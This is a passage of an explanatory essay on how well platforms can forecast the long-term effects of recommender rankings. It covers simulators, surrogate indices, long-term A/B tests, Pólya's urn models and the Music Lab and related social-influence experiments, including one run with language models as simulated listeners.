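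This is better evidence than a high score for seeming human, especially when another language model gives the score. But the results of all 55 tests already existed, so developers could have adjusted the simulator, even unintentionally, until it matched them. Page visits during a test also show only how people immediately react to a ranker. The Netflix experiment that agreed well with a model of viewing choices has the same limitation, because it measured which titles people switched to and not how their tastes developed.

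One older simulation correctly anticipated the direction of a field result. In 2009, Daniel Fleder and Kartik Hosanagar found in simulation that recommenders could make each person's purchases more diverse while making the whole market less so. Barlacchi and colleagues cite a later randomised experiment by Hosanagar and Dokyun Lee as evidence of the same pattern among real shoppers. But Weng and colleagues note that a randomised experiment on Spotify found the reverse. The simulation therefore showed a possible effect but could not predict which platforms would have it.

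None of these studies published a numerical forecast of how a new ranker would affect people over several months and then compared it with a later experiment. The 2020 paper *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, which itself relies heavily on simulation, warns that good performance in a simulator doesn't justify claims about real-world performance. A convincing test would freeze the simulator and record its forecasts before the experiment began. It would also include outcomes for which different simulators give different forecasts, since almost any simulator can predict that people will click more on a better ranking.

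### Short-term signs of long-term effects

Platforms can't wait for such tests, so they mostly extrapolate from short experiments. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The standard problem it describes is to use seven days of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a change in ranking will affect the number of daily users after six months.

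The usual method is a *surrogate index*. From past data, a platform learns the average long-term outcome $Y$ of people with short-term behaviour $S$, which gives a function $h(s) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s]$. The estimated long-term effect of a new ranker is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[h(S)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[h(S)].$$

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out the two assumptions behind this. *Surrogacy* means that once we know someone's short-term behaviour, also knowing which ranker they had doesn't help us predict their long-term outcome any better. *Comparability* means that short-term and long-term behaviour are related in the same way in the past data and in the new experiment.

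Suppose that, in past data, people who clicked on ten more posts a week used the app on five more days over the next six months. A new ranker adds ten clicks a week by promoting misleading headlines, so the surrogate index forecasts five more days of use. If people gradually get tired of being misled, the real effect could be negative. Surrogacy fails here because the ranker affects later use through people's trust as well as their clicks. The five-day estimate may also be wrong because people with more free time both click more and return more often, and the ranker doesn't change how much free time they have.

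Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer penalties for clickbait and other low-quality content. After a month, the group was more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts viewed, but after two years it was less active. YouTube instead demoted videos that it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had risen above the comparison group's. Facebook users who received only relevant notifications spent less time on the site at first and more after a year. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse, people initially put more effort into refining their searches, but then gradually came back less often.

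The experts at the workshop still thought such reversals were rare, and suspected that they get published more because they are interesting. In 95% of 200 Netflix tests, the two-week results led to the same launch decision as the two-month results. Microsoft looked for an experiment in which a significant effect had become significant in the other direction and couldn't find one. These results are reassuring for a company deciding what to launch, but they are weaker evidence about the feedback loop, because two months is short and a test with no clear effect at either point would also count as agreement.

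Even when an effect keeps its direction, its size can change a lot. According to the workshop, a ranking change on social media can take about a month to reach half of its long-term effect on daily use. If the effect approaches its final level at a steady rate, a seven-day test would capture only about 15% of the long-term effect. On the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. At Pinterest, by contrast, adding notification badges raised daily use by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%.

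More elaborate indices often do no better than the simplest proxy, the short-term effect on the platform's long-term measure. A simulator of the feedback loop would therefore have to beat this proxy to justify its extra assumptions. Testing new rankers on language models instead of people makes the problem harder because it requires two substitutions, each with its own assumptions. As *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) explains, the model's answers would have to stand in for people's short-term behaviour, which would then have to stand in for the long-term outcome.

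In a 21-month experiment at Pandora, statistical methods based on observational data often gave biased estimates of long-term effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, but few platforms have run enough of them to find good proxies for long-term effects. Their examples concern use, retention and revenue. To find a proxy for changes in taste, a platform would also need to measure tastes over the long term.

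## How far does chance limit prediction?

Better models and data could remove some errors in forecasts of the feedback loop, but others would remain even if a platform knew exactly how people respond and had recorded everything, because early chance events can decide where the loop ends up. How much these events matter depends on whether the loop strengthens or corrects them, and on whether the platform is forecasting the behaviour of one user, the behaviour of a whole population or the success of a particular item.

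### A known rule with an unknown outcome

In Pólya's urn, each draw of A makes another A more likely. Over many draws, the share of A approaches a fixed value. If the urn starts with one ball of each kind, that value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. So even for someone who knows the rule completely, the best forecast before the first draw is 50%, with a typical error of 29 percentage points.

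Forecasts improve once the draws begin. After $k$ draws of A among $n$, the final share follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for proportions:

$$\text{final share} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(k+1,\; n-k+1).$$

After eight A's in ten draws, A's final share follows a Beta(9, 3) distribution, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.12, and A still has a 3% chance of ending up in the minority. After 80 A's in 100 draws, the standard deviation is 0.04. On average, the first $n$ draws account for a fraction $n/(n+2)$ of the variance in the final share, so the first ten account for 83%.

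The same formula applies to the population with fixed tastes that produces identical logs. In that population, a good questionnaire might reveal each user's long-run share before the first choice, because the share is already settled. A questionnaire could not do this in the urn, where the share is not settled in advance.

Suppose 10,000 users each have their own urn. Nobody can predict where a particular user will end up, but about 1,000 of them will finish in each tenth of the range, and their average share will probably be within half a percentage point of 50%. If all 10,000 instead draw from one urn, perhaps because they follow the same popularity chart, there is only one final share, which could fall anywhere in the range, and adding users doesn't make it easier to predict. Recommenders combine the two cases, since they use each person's history but also learn from everyone which items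 are popular.

### Eight histories of the same songs

Real markets have only one history, which makes it hard to tell how much of a hit's success was luck. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports an experiment that created several histories at once. On a website called Music Lab, 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. A fifth saw no information about other people's choices. The site randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds" of about 700 people, where they could see how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero. The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in random order and then, in the eight worlds, with the most downloaded songs at the top.

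In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. A song's share of downloads also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group, and both effects were stronger when the site ranked songs by popularity. Songs that did very well in the independent group rarely failed elsewhere, and the least popular ones rarely became hits, but results for the rest varied widely. Salganik and colleagues conclude that this kind of unpredictability is inherent in the process, so more information about the songs or the listeners would not remove it.

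The top song was less arbitrary than this may suggest. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) reports that the same song was the most popular in seven of the eight worlds in the second experiment. The worlds were also small. In the first experiment, each had about 830 downloads, or 17 per song, so a few early visitors could make a large difference.

Music Lab also suggests a problem with ordinary A/B tests. If a platform tests two rankers on ten million users each, and all of a ranker's users share one log, it observes only one history per ranker. If different songs become the most popular, the platform can't tell whether the rankers or early chance events caused the difference. To find out, it would need several separate groups of users for each ranker, each group with its own log.

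### When does the better option recover?

The effects of early accidents may not last. Van de Rijt found that in 15 of Music Lab's 16 worlds, the later half of the downloads matched the independent group's ranking more closely than the earlier half did. In a new experiment, 5,068 people chose between pairs of options, such as two songs or two wallpapers. The option that fewer people preferred started with a false lead of about 93% to 7% but lost that lead in all seven pairs.

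Whether a false lead lasts depends on how strongly people respond to popularity. Let $f(s)$ be the probability that the next person chooses A when a share $s$ of earlier people chose it.

| Response to popularity | Example of $f(s)$ | Final share of A |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | $0.2 + 0.5s$ | 40%, wherever it starts |
| As in Pólya's urn | $s$ | Anything from 0 to 100% |
| Strong | $s^2/(s^2+(1-s)^2)$ | Close to 0 or 100%, depending on early choices |

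With the weak response, only 66.5% of the next people choose A when they see a false lead of 93%. The lead therefore shrinks, and it keeps shrinking as later people see a smaller lead. In every experiment that van de Rijt reviewed, people's response was too weak to sustain the false lead. Similarly, *The marginal majority effect* (2024) found that a system can get stuck when a slight majority influences people more than the difference in quality between two options does, and that it corrects itself otherwise.

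A recommender can make the response stronger by controlling what people see. In another version of van de Rijt's experiment, with 550 people, participants could choose only between options that two randomly selected predecessors had picked. If both had picked A, B wasn't available. Under this rule, the less preferred option kept its lead in two of the seven pairs. This is closer to how a feed works, since an unpopular video may not be shown again.

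Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, found that chance can have lasting effects on political opinions. They asked 4,581 Democrats and Republicans about 20 unfamiliar issues, such as banning cryptocurrencies. In eight separate groups, or "worlds", participants could see which party had been more likely to agree so far. In the first of two experiments, the party more likely to agree differed between worlds on 13 of the 20 issues. The first ten people's answers had a correlation of 0.67 with later party differences. Answers from people who saw no such information had a weaker correlation, which the paper gives as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another.

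The design made lock-in more likely because people saw which party was ahead but not by how much, so a lead of one percentage point looked the same as a lead of fifty. Macy and colleagues hid the margin deliberately, arguing that people in real life usually know which party supports something but not how strongly. In their second experiment, participants had to explain and predict each party's position before giving their own opinion, which weakened the influence of earlier answers. In that experiment, the independent answers predicted party differences better (a correlation of 0.69) than the first ten people's answers did (0.42).

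### Music Lab with language models

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran a version of Music Lab with language models instead of people, simulating 168,480 listeners on 13 models. Each listener, given a different description of age, country and musical taste, picked four of 48 new songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. They also reanalysed the original human data to see whether a song's later popularity depended more on the first 30 listeners or on its appeal to people who chose independently.

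| Correlation with a song's popularity | People, random order | People, ranked by popularity | Models, random order | Models, ranked by popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices of the first 30 listeners | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Independent appeal | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

In the human experiments, the first 30 listeners were the better predictor only when the site ranked songs by popularity. The comparison is rough, because 30 people downloaded only about 40 songs in total and the two experiments recruited from different parts of a website. But it fits the idea that ranking by past success makes early chance events matter more.

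The language models depended heavily on early choices even when the order was random, and their later choices did not reliably move back towards the songs' independent appeal. More capable models were less affected. A platform that tests rankers on simulated users could therefore overestimate how arbitrary its future hits will be, although Hashemi and colleagues caution that reading lyrics differs from listening to music.

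### Forecasting a hit before it starts

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict how often people on Twitter would share a link, using only information available before someone posted it. Their data covered 852 million tweets, including the links, their topics and the people posting them. Their best model explained 48% of the variance in how often links were shared. The past success of the person posting was almost as informative as everything else combined.

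A simulation of links spreading through a network of seven million people tested how much a perfect model could explain. The forecaster knew exactly how contagious each link was and who had posted it. When all links were equally contagious, this knowledge explained up to 93% of the variance at realistic settings. When contagiousness varied by 15% around a low average, it explained only 60%. Highly contagious links spread much more erratically, which outweighed the extra information that variation gave the forecaster. These limits come from a simple model of contagion with no recommender, so a real platform's limits could be quite different.

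Averages were much easier to predict. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier model that explained only about a third of the variance for individual links, though its predicted averages matched the real ones almost perfectly.

Forecasts are also much more accurate when they can use the first shares or sales, just as forecasts of Pólya's urn are more accurate after a few draws. Martin and colleagues call this "peeking". It can help a platform adjust a ranker that is already running, but not choose between two rankers that nobody has used.

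### When the loop corrects itself

If people get tired of what they have just had, early accidents tend to cancel out. The urn becomes a crude model of this satiation if each draw adds a ball of the other type.

| | Pólya's urn | Satiation urn |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next choice is A, after 8 A's in 10 | 75% | 25% |
| Expected share of A after 1,000 choices | 75% | 50% |
| Standard deviation of that share | 12 points | 0.9 points |

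In the satiation urn, the share of A approaches 50% wherever it starts. Once it gets there, each new choice is practically a coin toss, so the long-run share is much easier to forecast than the next choice. In Pólya's urn, a user with a strong habit is easy to predict one step ahead, but nobody could have predicted at the start which habit the user would form.

To predict satiation in real users, a platform would have to estimate the level to which their tastes return, and that level might change as they grow older or discover new styles. Some models also produce cycles of enthusiasm and boredom, and the timing of these cycles would be hard to forecast even if the average level of interest were not.

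The average across users can be predictable under either kind of feedback. With Pólya's urns that start evenly split, the expected share stays at 50% while individual users' shares diverge. The average moves only if something favours one side. If choosing A strengthened a taste for it but choosing B had no effect, every user's share of A would eventually approach 100%, and chance would affect only the speed. *Oh, Behave! Country Representation Dynamics Created by Feedback Loops* (2024) found a shift of this kind in simulated music recommendations. After 100 rounds with one algorithm, the average share of American music in the recommendations was 17% higher than in users' original listening.

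| What the platform wants to forecast | Reinforcing feedback | Balancing feedback |
|---|---|---|
| One user's long-run choices | Only after the early choices | Yes, if the resting level is known |
| The spread across separate users | Yes, and it is wide | Yes, and it is narrow |
| Which item wins on a shared chart | Poorly if the items are similar | Better, if one is clearly preferred |
| The direction of an average shift | Yes, if the rule favours one side | Yes, towards the resting level |

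All these forecasts require the right rule, and several different rules may fit the same logs.

### Outside shocks and new supply

So far, chance has come from people's own choices, but news, advertising and changes in fashion can also affect a loop. In Pólya's urn, such a shock has more effect the earlier it comes. If a campaign adds ten B balls after ten draws, eight of them A, the expected final share of A falls from 75% to 41%. After 1,000 draws, 800 of them A, the same campaign would lower it by less than one percentage point. In the satiation urn, the effect would fade in both cases.

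In a later Music Lab experiment, Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts tested the effect of a large shock by reversing the popularity chart partway through. Van de Rijt reports that this gave the less appealing song an advantage in 20 of the 24 pairs of swapped songs, but the better song gained ground afterwards in all 20. Even the top song, which had dropped to the bottom of the list of 48, received more downloads than its rival after the swap, though by only 75 to 74 in one of the two worlds.

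Other shocks can have lasting effects, and old logs may contain nothing that predicts them. Macy and colleagues cite President Nixon's wage and price controls of 1971, after which many Republicans reversed their position on them. Music Lab and the experiments on political opinions excluded news and advertising, so their results don't show how much these add to the uncertainty.

Creators can also change what is available to recommend. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026), 1,008 people took part in an artificial market for small black-and-white images. Each person saw up to 12 images, chose one, changed between 1 and 24 of its 256 pixels and added the result to the collection. Some could also see how often earlier participants had chosen each image, and according to the paper, this feedback constrained innovation.

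An accidental hit can grow into a whole genre if creators copy whatever is popular, but it may lose some of its lead if they look for gaps instead. A platform might forecast reactions to a new cooking video from reactions to similar ones, but this is much harder for a style that doesn't exist yet. For example, listening logs from 1970 would have contained no reactions to hip-hop.
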